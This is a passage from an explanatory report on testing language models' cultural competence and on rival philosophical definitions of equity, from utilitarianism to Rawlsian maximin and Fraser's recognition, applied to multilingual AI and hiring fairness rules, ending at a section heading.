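The survey results also don't fit the idea of a tourist gaze well, because respondents themselves named buildings and places far more often than customs or values. The question may have encouraged this by mentioning artifacts first, and the category is broad enough to include a temple that matters to someone for religious reasons. The survey also asked for the most important things, while many of the models' prompts imitated general enquiries, for which a broad overview is a sensible answer. Giving the models the survey question would make the comparison fairer.

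### When names and wording pass for culture

If a model's French stories are full of French details and its Chinese stories full of Chinese ones, it seems to understand both cultures. Feng and colleagues tested how much of this impression comes from names and wording. They had a model extract cultural markers, such as dishes, festivals and place names, from the stories and news reports. It then rated each marker's relevance to an English-, French- and Chinese-speaking setting from 1 to 7. For each text, the advantage of its own setting is

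advantage = relevance to own setting − average relevance to the other two

The average advantage was positive for every language, from 2.4 points for English stories to 4.8 for French news.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess which language each marker came from.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
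| Translated, with names replaced | 55.8% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% |

Much of the apparent difference between cultures therefore came from the language itself and from names such as "Monsieur Léon". Replacing names probably removes too much, since a name like "Latin Quarter" is part of a culture as well as a clue to the language. Even so, the classifier did better than chance, so some differences remained in the content.

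The markers were also rare, found in only 6.6% of the stories and reports, so the positive scores describe a small minority of what the models wrote. The model that extracted the markers may have missed some, and nobody checked whether it did.

A model used as a judge can make the same mistake as a casual reader. *Not What, But How* (2026) warns that it can take an answer for an insider's view just because the answer is not in English. Such a judge could take the Boston novelist's wedding scene for an insider's view because it has Yoruba names and a few Yoruba phrases, even if the wedding were nothing like one Adunni would recognize.

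## Testing cultural competence rather than cultural facts

Most tests of models' cultural knowledge check one fact at a time, so a model could pass them and still write an unconvincing wedding scene for the Boston novelist.

### What fact tests ask

BLEnD, one of the best-known tests, asks about everyday life, such as which snack is most common among schoolchildren in a country or what time people there have dinner. Native speakers wrote the original questions and answered them without search engines or language models. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-place pairings for a contest between research teams. Native speakers, usually five per pairing, supplied the answers. A model's short answer counted as correct only if it matched one of theirs exactly, apart from details such as accents and word endings.

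The best team averaged 59.5% on the new pairings, the same score that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got with a simple prompt. GPT-4.1's scores varied widely by place and language.

| Questions about | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Philippines (Tagalog) | 64.4 | 61.2 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6 | 47.4 |
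| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Because of exact matching, these scores probably understate what the models know. The organizers chose it because an answer close in meaning to the correct one can still be culturally wrong. For example, bread and a croissant are different breakfasts.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, 2025) tests models with questions such as "What utensils do the Chinese usually use?" Models often did badly on questions like this one, which have more than one right answer, because they tended to settle on just one. GPT-4o did best overall, beating France's Mistral on European culture and China's DeepSeek on Chinese culture. All the models were weaker on North Africa, South America and the Middle East.

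CulturalBench keeps a question only if at least four of five people from the culture agree on the answer. This makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes most topics on which members of a culture disagree.

### Separating knowledge from language

A low score in Irish could mean that a model knows little about Ireland or that it is bad at Irish. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked culturally neutral and culturally specific questions in both English and the local language, and estimated each model's ability θ in all four conditions from

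P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where b is the difficulty of the question. The gap on neutral questions, local ability minus English ability, measures skill in the language. Subtracting it from the same gap on cultural questions leaves what they call the knowledge gap.

For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was −1.22 on neutral questions and −0.27 on cultural ones, so the knowledge gap was 0.95 in favour of the local language. With these gaps, a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 41% chance in the local language if the question were neutral and a 64% chance if it were cultural. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the model-language combinations that Zhang and colleagues highlight. They conclude that a model's scores in a local language often underestimate its knowledge of the culture.

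Translation could explain part of the knowledge gap. The neutral questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language, so each set loses something when translated into the other language. If translation alone lowered ability by 0.3 in each direction, it would create a gap of 0.6. The researchers kept only English translations that native speakers rated highly, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

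### The argument that culture is not trivia

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, make a more basic objection to collecting cultural facts. Their argument has three steps:

1. People create culture by interacting, so it is not a fixed set of facts about a group.
2. Text about a group records what people say about it, which is different from what its members do.
3. A dataset of facts mined from such text therefore contains stereotypes.

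For the first step, they cite a quarrel between two Latina students from rival gangs at an American high school. Lupe challenges Patricia in Spanish, and Patricia retorts that Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough to use with her. Both treat Spanish as a sign of being Mexican, and the quarrel strengthens that association. A dataset might record that many Mexican Americans speak Spanish but would miss what Lupe was claiming by speaking it.

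The second step depends on indexicality, the way a word or style points to a social meaning. Many people in the American Midwest say "pop" for the drink that others call "soda". When a Midwesterner orders a pop, the word is a clue to where she comes from, even if nobody remarks on it. Linguists call this a first-order index. Once Americans notice the pattern and start talking about it, the association becomes part of American culture, a higher-order index that a comedian could use to play a Midwesterner.

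A program that searches the web for statements about Midwesterners learns how the people who wrote them see Midwesterners. Zhou and colleagues call the results stereotypes in the sense used by the sociolinguist William Labov, for whom a stereotype is a feature of speech that people talk about. A stereotype can be accurate and harmless, like the Midwestern use of "pop" for soda, but it can also outlast the facts behind it. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in healthcare or higher education.

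Zhou and colleagues also counted the limitations that researchers admitted to in 57 papers on culture and language models from 2022 to 2024.

| Limitation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Covers only a few cultures | 40% |
| Proxy captures culture poorly | 37% |
| Too coarse to show variation within a group | 28% |
| May collect stereotypes as if they were knowledge | 14% |
| Does not change as culture changes | 12% |

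These figures include only the problems that researchers chose to mention, so the true rates are probably higher. For example, far more than 12% of cultural tests are fixed lists of questions.

The argument doesn't make fact tests useless, and Zhou and colleagues say they are not dismissing the datasets. It applies most strongly to facts mined from online discussions. It applies less to BLEnD, whose answers come from people describing their own surroundings, though someone who names the most common snack in their country is still generalizing about the country. The argument also applies more to the tests than to the models. A model learns from novels, letters and arguments as well as statements about cultures, so it may have picked up habits that nobody remarks on and no list of facts includes.

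Fact tests are better at showing that a model lacks cultural competence than at showing that it has it. A chatbot that doesn't know what people eat at a Yoruba wedding will probably give poor advice about the menu, but even if it knows the food, it may misjudge what a Yoruba woman should say to her brother.

### Insiders' categories and thick description

Anthropologists distinguish between emic categories, which the members of a culture use themselves, and etic categories, which an outsider can apply to any culture. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics describes the sounds people make when they speak, while phonemics describes which differences between those sounds matter to speakers of a particular language.

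In kinship, for example, an anthropologist comparing many societies might use an etic scheme that records every relative's sex, generation and relative age. The English words "brother" and "sister" distinguish siblings by sex, while the Yoruba words *ẹ̀gbọ́n* and *àbúrò* distinguish older siblings from younger ones, whatever their sex. A chatbot that translates "brother" correctly could still overlook whether Adunni is older or younger than her brother, which may affect how she should speak to him.

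BLEnD combines the two approaches. Its original questions came from people writing about their own cultures, but most of the 17 added pairings used translations of those questions. A Bulgarian might therefore get a question about the Mid-Autumn Festival, an East Asian holiday. Bulgarians could reply that it didn't apply to them, but they couldn't add questions about their own culture.

Thick description also concerns what outsiders miss. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description, such as a film of their eyelids, would be the same for both, but a thick description would explain that only one of them is sending a signal. A third boy might close his eye to make fun of the wink. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the example famous and argued that researchers should use thick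 description to interpret actions.

Researchers can use a fact test to check whether a model knows what a wink means, but not easily whether it would recognize one in the middle of a conversation.

### Letting members of a culture set the criteria

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, asked people what a good portrayal of their culture would look like. They worked with 37 participants in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who suggested prompts for AI-generated images, such as Punjabi women outside a mosque in Lahore. Each participant first judged the results alone, then discussed them with others in a four-hour workshop. The researchers deliberately did not define "good" or "representation". They grouped the participants' comments into five criteria:

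- **Incorrectness:** a specific object looks wrong. The model could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness:** expected things are absent. One Sri Lankan noted that none of the images showed a beach, although the country is an island.
- **Specificity:** details belong to the wrong group. An Indian participant pointed out that a Marathi sari differs from others.
- **Coherence:** the parts don't belong together. One image showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody would do so.
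- **Connotation:** the image suggests something objectionable. In one set, every Pakistani man had a beard, which participants recognized as a Western stereotype.

Only the first criterion resembles a fact test. An image could get every object right and still fail on the other four.

The participants sometimes disagreed about what images should show. One Pakistani participant wanted some of the women to wear modern clothes, while another thought that images should show the culture and not "a small minority of women". They also debated whether an image of a city should leave out its electricity poles. A participant from Kashmir said that adding women in hijabs might make an image more diverse elsewhere, but that in Kashmir it would only show the majority.

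The study covered images, but its criteria suit stories as well. A reader from Ibadan could say that a wedding scene has the right food and the wrong people giving orders, which would be a failure of coherence. The criteria are not purely emic, though, since participants supplied the judgements and the researchers decided how to group them. The researchers also chose their participants for variety, so the results can't show how common each complaint is. (Whose judgement should count when participants disagree is a separate problem.)

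### Culture in ordinary tasks

Even writing an email can be a cultural task. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should examine every test for cultural assumptions. Emails to a superior in Korea often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. If a test rewards emails that get straight to the point, it will penalize a model for writing the email that a Korean manager expects. Similarly, a chatbot that replies to a question with the Korean for "Good question!" may sound awkward even if its grammar is correct, because the phrase follows English habits of conversation.

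The choice of tasks can also favour some users. Researchers often test whether models can tell if a beer review is positive, which is of little use where alcohol is illegal. They less often test how well models polish the English of people who learned it as a second language, though millions need this.

Human judges' ratings also vary with their culture. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. They also cite a finding that people in five English-speaking countries disagreed considerably about what counts as hate speech. Their paper calls for better tests but does not report results from one, so although it makes a good case that ordinary tasks depend on culture, it does not show how often models fail at them.

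### Following one question through three stages

The Google Research paper *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) divides cultural competence into three abilities. Sensing is noticing that the answer to a question depends on culture. Scoping is working out which culture is relevant. Fluency is giving a suitable answer, which requires accurate knowledge, awareness of variety within the culture, and the skill to adapt content and tone.

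One of their examples is a user who asks how best to disagree with a boss in a meeting.

1. **Sensing:** The model should recognize that the answer varies between cultures, unlike the chemical symbol for gold.
2. **Scoping:** The question doesn't name a place, so the model should look for clues. These might include the language, earlier messages, the user's location or a British word such as "flat". Clues can conflict, as when someone in the United States writes "flat". If they don't settle the matter, the model should ask.
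3. **Fluency:** If the workplace is Dutch, the model should suggest a direct, factual debate. If it is Japanese, the model should suggest an indirect approach or waiting for a private moment.

Most fact tests name the country in the question, so they skip the first two stages and can overestimate a model's usefulness. To use invented figures, suppose a model senses correctly 90% of the time, then scopes correctly 80% of the time, and then answers well 70% of the time. A test that names the country would give it about 70%, but a user who doesn't mention a country would get a good answer only about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50). The problem would affect Adunni most when she writes in English, because her language would then give the model no clue.

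The recommended answers for the Netherlands and Japan are less convincing. Dev and colleagues justify them by the Netherlands' low and Japan's high "power distance", a dimension Hofstede based on country averages. A Japanese start-up may be more informal than a Dutch bank, so a test that rewards these answers could reward the kind of stereotype Zhou and colleagues warn about. A better answer might include a question about how this boss usually reacts to criticism.

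The framework is a plan for measurement and doesn't include scores for any models. Dev and colleagues propose checking facts against a database of cultural knowledge and having people, or models trained to imitate them, judge tone and appropriateness. They acknowledge that the judges may prefer what the dominant group in a country expects. They also warn that rewarding a model for following existing norms could reinforce oppressive ones.

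Zhou and colleagues recommend the narrower goal of localization, or adapting a particular product to a particular audience. For a health chatbot, users' familiarity with medical terms may matter more than their nationality. Localization makes competence easier to define, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single audience or task.

### Whether fact scores predict performance in open tasks

If models that did well on fact tests also wrote better stories and gave better advice, researchers could keep using the cheaper tests. There is little direct evidence either way.

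In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) had six models, including GPT-3.5, write children's stories and explain topics such as elections for people of 193 nationalities. The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated attempts for the same nationality, so the models were adapting to the reader. But some of the adaptations were superficial. The words most typical of GPT-3.5's stories for Nigerian children included Lagos and several Yoruba names, but also "simba", the word for lion in Swahili, an East African language.

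The researchers also checked whether countries with similar values got similar texts. The correlations were weak, mostly slightly positive with Hofstede's dimensions and slightly negative with the World Values Survey. Bhatt and Diaz conclude that a model could reproduce every country's survey answers and still lack competence in real tasks. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they didn't compare the models' scores on surveys or fact tests with the quality of their stories. Their similarity measure also counts shared words, so it could rate stories for Swedish and Norwegian children as different when they express the same values with different names and places.

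A model could answer every question about Ghanaian food correctly and still never suggest a Ghanaian dish. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined what models mention when a prompt names no country. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o questions such as which dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef, and matched the answers against a database of dishes, festivals, landmarks and other items from 29 countries. American items appeared by far the most often, and items from Indonesia, Ghana and Morocco hardly appeared. The database draws heavily on Wikidata, which documents many non-Western countries poorly, so the method may have missed some items from those countries.

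Results on one open task may not predict results on another either. Oh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lum and colleagues in which results on short trick questions about gender bias did not predict bias in bedtime stories or English lessons, nor did bias in the stories predict bias in the lessons. If cultural competence works the same way, a model that writes a good wedding scene may still give Adunni bad advice, and researchers would have to test each use separately.

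### The cost of richer tests

Separate tests take a lot of work. The South Asian workshops took about 148 hours of participants' time, for images from only three countries. Stepanyan and colleagues, by contrast, spent less than $150 running their two models, although building the database cost more. Their automated collection covered seven subjects in 29 countries, but they had the resources to ask local communities about only three subjects in nine countries. Those communities added roughly 200 new items per subject.

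Cheaper data collection also requires compromises about whose customs to include. Three local people checked the less popular items that a model had suggested, and an item stayed in the database if at least one of them recognized it. CulturalBench requires agreement from four of five people. The more lenient rule keeps more minority customs than the stricter one, but it also lets in more mistakes.

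Results from richer tests are also harder to compare across cultures. If Pakistanis and Sri Lankans each choose their own criteria, a model's scores in the two countries aren't directly comparable. Dev and colleagues suggest converting results into a common unit, such as errors per hundred questions. But if judges count ten errors in Seoul and fifteen in Accra, the model may be worse in Accra or the judges there may be stricter.

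The usual way to check whether one group judges more strictly than the other is to have both judge some of the same answers. But then some judges would be rating a culture other than their own, and researchers ask insiders to avoid that. A Pakistani participant in the workshops said he would bring his own biases to judging images of Africa. Researchers could compare the groups on culturally neutral answers instead, but groups that are equally strict about arithmetic may still differ in how strictly they judge answers about weddings.

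## Rival definitions of equity

Even if the judges in Seoul and Accra were equally strict, their scores would not show which distribution of quality is fair. Suppose a developer has reliable scores, out of 100, for its chatbot's quality in the languages of three communities, but can afford to improve it in only one language. The developer's tests suggest that a chatbot is usable if it scores at least 60.

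| | Improve A | Improve B | Improve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Score before and after | 80 → 83 | 55 → 61 | 30 → 50 |
| Points gained × speakers | 300 million | 60 million | 20 million |
| People who gain a usable chatbot | 0 | 10 million | 0 |
| Lowest of the three scores afterwards | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Gap between highest and lowest afterwards | 53 | 50 | 30 |

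Improving A brings the greatest total benefit, improving B gives the most people a good enough chatbot, and improving C helps the worst off most and narrows the gap. Philosophers have defended each of these aims, and ranking the projects with a metric means favouring one aim over the others.

### The greatest total benefit

Utilitarians care only about the sum of benefits. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) states the underlying principle that it is in itself better if people are better off. By this standard A ranks first, with 5 times the benefit of B and 15 times that of C.

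The best-known objection comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, quoted in Chappell's *Value Receptacles*: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Someone may sensibly accept a bad year in exchange for ten better ones because they live through all of them, but C's speakers get nothing from the 3 points that go to A.

The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, in a passage quoted in the blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005). Adding up benefits does that. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a page on a website about utilitarianism, adds that many arguments for the theory don't involve treating society as one big person. These replies show that utilitarians don't ignore C's speakers, but are less help to a developer who has to explain to those speakers why a slight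 improvement for people with a good chatbot came first.

### Equality and levelling down

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) applies a strict version of this idea to language models. It defines linguistic fairness as zero variance across languages in a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors.

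Improving C would cut the gap from 50 points to 30. The developer could instead cut it to 25 by making the chatbot worse for A until A scored 55, which would leave 100 million people worse off and nobody better off. The variance of the three scores would also be lower, at 139 compared with 172 after improving C.

This is the levelling down objection. Most egalitarians also care about total benefit, so they can agree that the developer should not do this. But they must still say that the result would be better in one way, which critics deny.

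Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that the critics rely on the slogan that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. He rejects the slogan because it would rule out other widely held ideals, such as that people should fare as well as they deserve. If unfairness is bad in itself, removing it can be an improvement in one respect even when nobody gains.

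Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, thinks this misses the point. Someone can accept that justice sometimes matters even when it benefits nobody, and still find it hard to believe that a misfortune is in any way good because it leaves everyone equally badly off. He still calls the objection forceful but not decisive.

Egalitarians can avoid the objection by opposing only unfair treatment, not inequality as such. C's speakers could then demand better service for themselves but not worse service for A's speakers. This version suits language models fairly well, because developers cause part of the inequality, for instance when they choose a tokenizer's vocabulary. It offers less guidance on inequality that nobody caused.

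### Priority to the worst off

Rawls's own alternative is the difference principle. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) explains that it allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest possible advantage to the least well off. People also call it the maximin rule, because it maximizes the minimum. Improving C raises the lowest score from 30 to 50, while the other two projects leave it at 30.

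Maximin doesn't account for how much anyone else could gain, so it would still favor C if C gained one point and A could gain 15. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit describes a more flexible principle, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike equality, priority doesn't depend on comparing people with each other. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe because of the altitude, not because other people are lower down. The Priority View therefore gives no reason to level down.

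The Priority View does not always favour C, because a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a smaller one to the worst off. C beats A only if a point for one of C's speakers counts for more than 15 times as much as a point for one of A's. C beats B only if it counts for more than 3 times as much as a point for one of B's. Parfit offers no formula for these weights and says we have to use our judgement, so two developers who both accept the Priority View could fund different projects.

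The Priority View is also controversial when nobody knows who is worse off. In one of Parfit's examples, either Tom is at level 10 and Ted at 80 or the reverse, with equal probability. We can raise whoever is badly off from 10 to 20, or whoever is well off from 80 to 91. The second option gives each man a higher expected gain, 5.5 instead of 5, but the first is better according to the Priority View. Critics question choosing what is expectably worse for everyone affected. Parfit answers that one of the two men really is at level 10, and the second option would leave him there. A developer without test results for two small languages would face much the same choice.

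*Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that Rawls's complaint against utilitarianism also applies to the Priority View, because both fail to distinguish properly between a trade-off within one person's life and a conflict between the claims of different people.

### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same amount. If 60 points is enough, the developer should improve B, because that brings 10 million people up to that level.

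Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, sets out two common objections to Frankfurt's view. One is that a small gain for people just below the line takes priority over a much larger gain for people far below it, as B's 6 points do over C's 20. The other is that no inequality above the line matters under this view, even if B stayed at 61 while A rose to 99.

Most defenders of sufficiency now hold a milder view, that giving people enough, or as close to enough as possible, comes before other goals but doesn't replace them. On this view, C's progress towards 60 counts too. Each of B's speakers would move 5 points closer to the line and each of C's 20, so B's total gain is still larger, at 50 million points to C's 20 million, if every point below the line counts equally. C's gain is larger if points for its speakers, who are further below the line, count for more than 2.5 times as much. Knight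 objects that this view still gives the line too much importance, because any gain below it would take precedence over any gain above it, however large. He suggests treating sufficiency as one goal to weigh against others.

The result also depends heavily on where the line is set. At 62 points, none of the projects would take anyone over it. At 50, B's speakers would already have enough, so the developer should improve C.

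All four principles assume that the scores measure how much people benefit. Parfit stipulates that each extra unit in his examples is a roughly equal benefit, whoever receives it, but an extra point on a test need not be. If a chatbot is useless below 60 points, raising C from 30 to 50 helps nobody, and a developer who gives priority to the worst off should choose B. Knight points out that such a threshold matters on any of the theories, so the developer should find out what people can do with the chatbot at each score before debating which theory is right.

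### What multilingual researchers have chosen

In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) applied these principles to choosing between two models when neither is better in every language. They found that researchers usually chose the model with the higher average across languages, without explaining why this was the right standard. They recommended considering maximin instead, which selects the model with the higher lowest score, and using the second-lowest score to break ties.

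In a 2020 comparison of four models, XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tests. When the results were reanalysed using maximin, another model, MMTE, came out ahead on three of them.

| Test | XLM-R: average | XLM-R: lowest | MMTE: average | MMTE: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

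The first row strongly supports MMTE, which raises the worst language's score by 27 points with almost no loss on average. In the second row, maximin lowers the average score by 7 points to raise the lowest from 1.3 to 3.9, and both of those low scores are too poor to be useful. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine such outliers before applying any rule, since a single unreliable test could decide the result.

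The first of their two arguments for maximin is mathematical. If a model that is at least as good in every language counts as better, and narrowing the gap between two languages is an improvement when the rest stay the same, then maximin follows from a few further conditions. One is that applying the same increasing function to every score must not change which model ranks higher. This rules out ranking models by their average score. Suppose one model scores 0.9 and 0.1 in two languages and another scores 0.55 in both. The second has the higher average, but if we square all the scores, the first has the higher average. The condition is reasonable if scores show only which result is better. Anyone who thinks the size of a gain matters, as Parfit does, has a reason to reject it.

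The second argument should appeal to utilitarians. Nobody knows how much each language or task will matter in a few years, and the model with the highest lowest score is the safest choice if the weights could turn out to be the worst possible for whichever model is chosen.

The rule that Choudhury and Deshpande call utilitarian gives each language equal weight, however many people speak it, unlike the total benefit in the three-community example. Under this rule the developer should improve C, because that raises the average by 6.7 points, compared with 2 for B and 1 for A. Choudhury and Deshpande treat languages as the recipients of fairness because the tests measure linguistic tasks, not usefulness to speakers. This describes the tests accurately, but it weakens the link to philosophy, since Rawls and Parfit were writing about people and a language cannot be badly off.

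Maximin also requires knowing which language a model performs worst in, and that language may well have no test. *LITMUS Predictor* (Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that estimates a model's performance in languages without enough labelled data. A developer could apply maximin to these estimates, but the decision would then depend on a prediction about one of the languages the developer knows least about.

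Other researchers have applied the principles to training. *Measuring justice in machine learning* describes 2018 work by Hashimoto and colleagues on software that predicts the next word as someone types. They treated accuracy as the resource and used the difference principle to shift some of it from speakers of standard American English to speakers of African American English. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) offers a range of training objectives for machine learning in general that fall between the two philosophies. It often found a trade-off between them, so the designer has to decide how much total benefit to give up for the worst off.

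A single score per language also hides differences between its speakers. In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) tested three older models on the same fill-in-the-blank texts in four languages and compared their answers with those of people whose gender and native language were known. The models matched the answers of different groups almost equally well in Spanish but very unequally in German. A developer who raised language C's score from 30 to 50 might therefore have mainly helped some of its speakers.

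### Redistribution and recognition

All these principles distribute something, such as accuracy or usefulness. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that justice also requires something else. Fraser (1996), in *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, distinguishes claims for redistribution, which concern resources and work, from claims for recognition, which concern how a society portrays and interprets its members. Fraser describes three injustices of recognition, and earlier findings about language models offer a likely example of each:

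- **Cultural domination** means living under another culture's ways of interpreting and communicating. A test that marks down an email for opening with the weather, as a Korean manager would expect, imposes one.
- **Nonrecognition** means being invisible. Three African regions never appeared in 280 travel recommendations.
- **Disrespect** means routine disparagement through stereotypes, such as image after image of Pakistani men with beards.

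The philosopher Charles Taylor made recognition a central topic in the 1990s with his essay *The Politics of Recognition*. Taylor thinks people form their identities partly through how others see them, so a demeaning picture of them can do damage, especially if they come to believe it. An extract in New Learning Online's *Charles Taylor on the Politics of Multiculturalism* describes a politics of equal dignity, which gives all citizens the same rights so that none are second-class. Taylor contrasts this with a politics that recognizes what is distinctive about each group. Fraser summarizes the worry that rules which ignore differences can impose the dominant group's norms as if they were universal and make everyone else adapt to them.

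A group can therefore receive equal service and still suffer misrecognition. A model might give Adunni advice in Yoruba that is as good as anyone gets in English, but give the Boston novelist Yoruba characters who are all villagers or fraudsters. Thousands of readers would then have a worse picture of Yoruba people.

Averaging a service score and a portrayal score can hide a low score on one behind a high score on the other. A model with 90 for service and 40 for portrayal would tie with a model that has 65 for both. Taking the lower of the two scores would prevent this, but only if 40 for portrayal were as bad as 40 for service, and nobody has established how the two scales compare.

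Redistribution and recognition treat differences between groups in opposite ways. Redistribution aims to remove them. In Fraser's example, the working class, as orthodox Marxists understand it, needs to stop existing as a class rather than have its difference recognized. Recognition often aims to preserve differences, or at least to stop people from ranking them. A dispersion measure suits redistribution, because equal accuracy everywhere is a good result. But the same measure applied to portrayals would give a perfect score to a model that described every wedding in the world the same way.

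Fraser wants one theory of justice that covers both kinds of claim, but her view is compatible with reporting two scores. Young, in *Unruly Categories*, objects that opposing the two kinds of claim obscures how closely economics and culture are connected. For example, if schools and employers look down on a language, people write less in it, so models have less text to learn from and serve its speakers less well. Separate scores can show which problem a model has, but they don't show that the problems have separate causes.

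### When a majority demeans a minority

Recognizing a group usually means recognizing the views of its majority, which sometimes demean other members. Fraser (2000) warns in *Rethinking Recognition* that questions of identity have fuelled both ethnic cleansing and the movements that resist it. Suppose 80% of people in a country say that homosexuality is never justifiable. A model could match this opinion in three ways.

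A language model could describe the opinion that homosexuality is wrong. For example, if a student asks what people in a particular place think, the model could answer that about 80% disapprove and the rest don't, and perhaps that young people differ from their parents. The model could also adopt the opinion, telling users in its own voice that homosexuality is wrong. Or it could act on the opinion, for example by ranking a gay applicant for a flat below the others.

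A model can meet one of the three definitions and fail another. A gay man who lives in that country may need an accurate description of public opinion more than anyone, because he has to decide whom he can safely tell. A model that understated the figure to spare his feelings could put him in danger. But if he asked whether there was something wrong with him, he would be worse off with a model that had adopted the majority's view.

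Survey metrics often blur this distinction. When researchers compare a model's default answers with a population's, a perfect score on this question would require the model to express the majority's view to about four users in five. When they instruct a model to answer as a citizen of the country and it refuses, they can't easily determine whether it lacks information about local opinion or avoids expressing that opinion. Asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer avoids the problem, since it can report a view without expressing it.

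There is a strong case for matching a population's views more closely than models do now. A model that doesn't share those views isn't neutral, since models tend by default to agree with secular and educated Europeans, and a few companies in a few countries decide how to train them. If hundreds of millions of people get advice from a system that treats their ideas about family and religion as errors, that looks much like what Fraser calls cultural domination. The companies have no mandate to reform other societies, and their own moral views may be mistaken. Social change may also last longer when it comes from arguments among a society's own members.

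However, the same reasoning limits how far a model should match the majority opinion in a culture. If it is wrong to subject people to interpretations that are hostile to them, it is wrong whether the hostility comes from people in California or from their neighbours. The minority are also members of the culture, and many of them use the same chatbot. Matching the majority would treat them worse than everyone else in the name of respect for their own group. Fraser assumes that a programme for cultural justice is defensible only if it secures civil liberties and political rights. Rawls's point about separate persons also applies, since the satisfaction many people get from hearing their opinion confirmed does not compensate the person whom that opinion demeans.

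The list of rights is itself disputed, and a company that writes one may reintroduce its own culture, which is a good reason to keep the list short. Few of the differences that cultural metrics measure involve basic rights. A model can adapt to the user on how bluntly to disagree with a boss, how much grown children owe their parents and how important God is in life. A limit set by rights would apply mainly to denying people equal standing or helping others to harm them. It would be strictest on a model's actions, would still allow the model to discuss the majority's reasons fairly, and would not restrict accurate description.

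Such a limit would change how researchers should interpret a gap in agreement. For example, much of the gap that Wightman and colleagues found between Muslims and Protestants may come from questions about gay rights and gender equality. To close that part of the gap by changing the models' default answers, a developer would have to make those answers less supportive of equal rights. Reporting agreement on those questions separately would be better, so that a model doesn't lose fairness points for refusing to demean some of its users.

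## How judgements of fairness differ between societies

The rival definitions of equity come mostly from philosophers in Britain and North America. If people elsewhere judge fairness differently, a developer who bases a metric on one of these definitions may be imposing a local idea of fairness on them. Most of the evidence on whether judgements differ between societies concerns decisions that accept some people and reject others, such as hiring. Computer scientists have written precise rules for such decisions, and these also apply when an employer uses a language model to rank applicants.

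### Four ways to fill twenty jobs

Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for 20 jobs, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women are qualified. The table shows how four group-fairness rules would divide the jobs. Each rule requires some quantity to be the same for both groups.

| Rule | What must be equal | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Number of people hired | 10 | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants hired (20%) | 12 | 8 |
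| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants hired (50%) | 15 | 5 |
| Equalized odds | The same, plus the share of unqualified applicants hired (0%) | 15 | 5 |

Equal numbers and demographic parity both ignore qualifications. The equal-numbers criterion gives each group the same weight, much as counting languages does with languages, while demographic parity gives each applicant the same weight, much as counting speakers does with speakers.

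In the last two rows, the employer is assumed to recognize qualified people and hire only them. Real employers make mistakes, and then equal opportunity and equalized odds can lead to different results. Suppose the employer hires 40% of the qualified applicants, 12 men and 4 women, and fills the remaining four jobs with unqualified people. This satisfies equal opportunity whoever gets those four jobs. If they all went to women, the totals would be 12 men and 8 women, which would also satisfy demographic parity. But an unqualified woman would then have a 13% chance of a job and an unqualified man would have none. Equalized odds requires those chances to be equal, so the employer would have to hire two of the 30 unqualified men and two of the 30 unqualified women, for totals of 14 men and 6 women.

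### When the rules conflict

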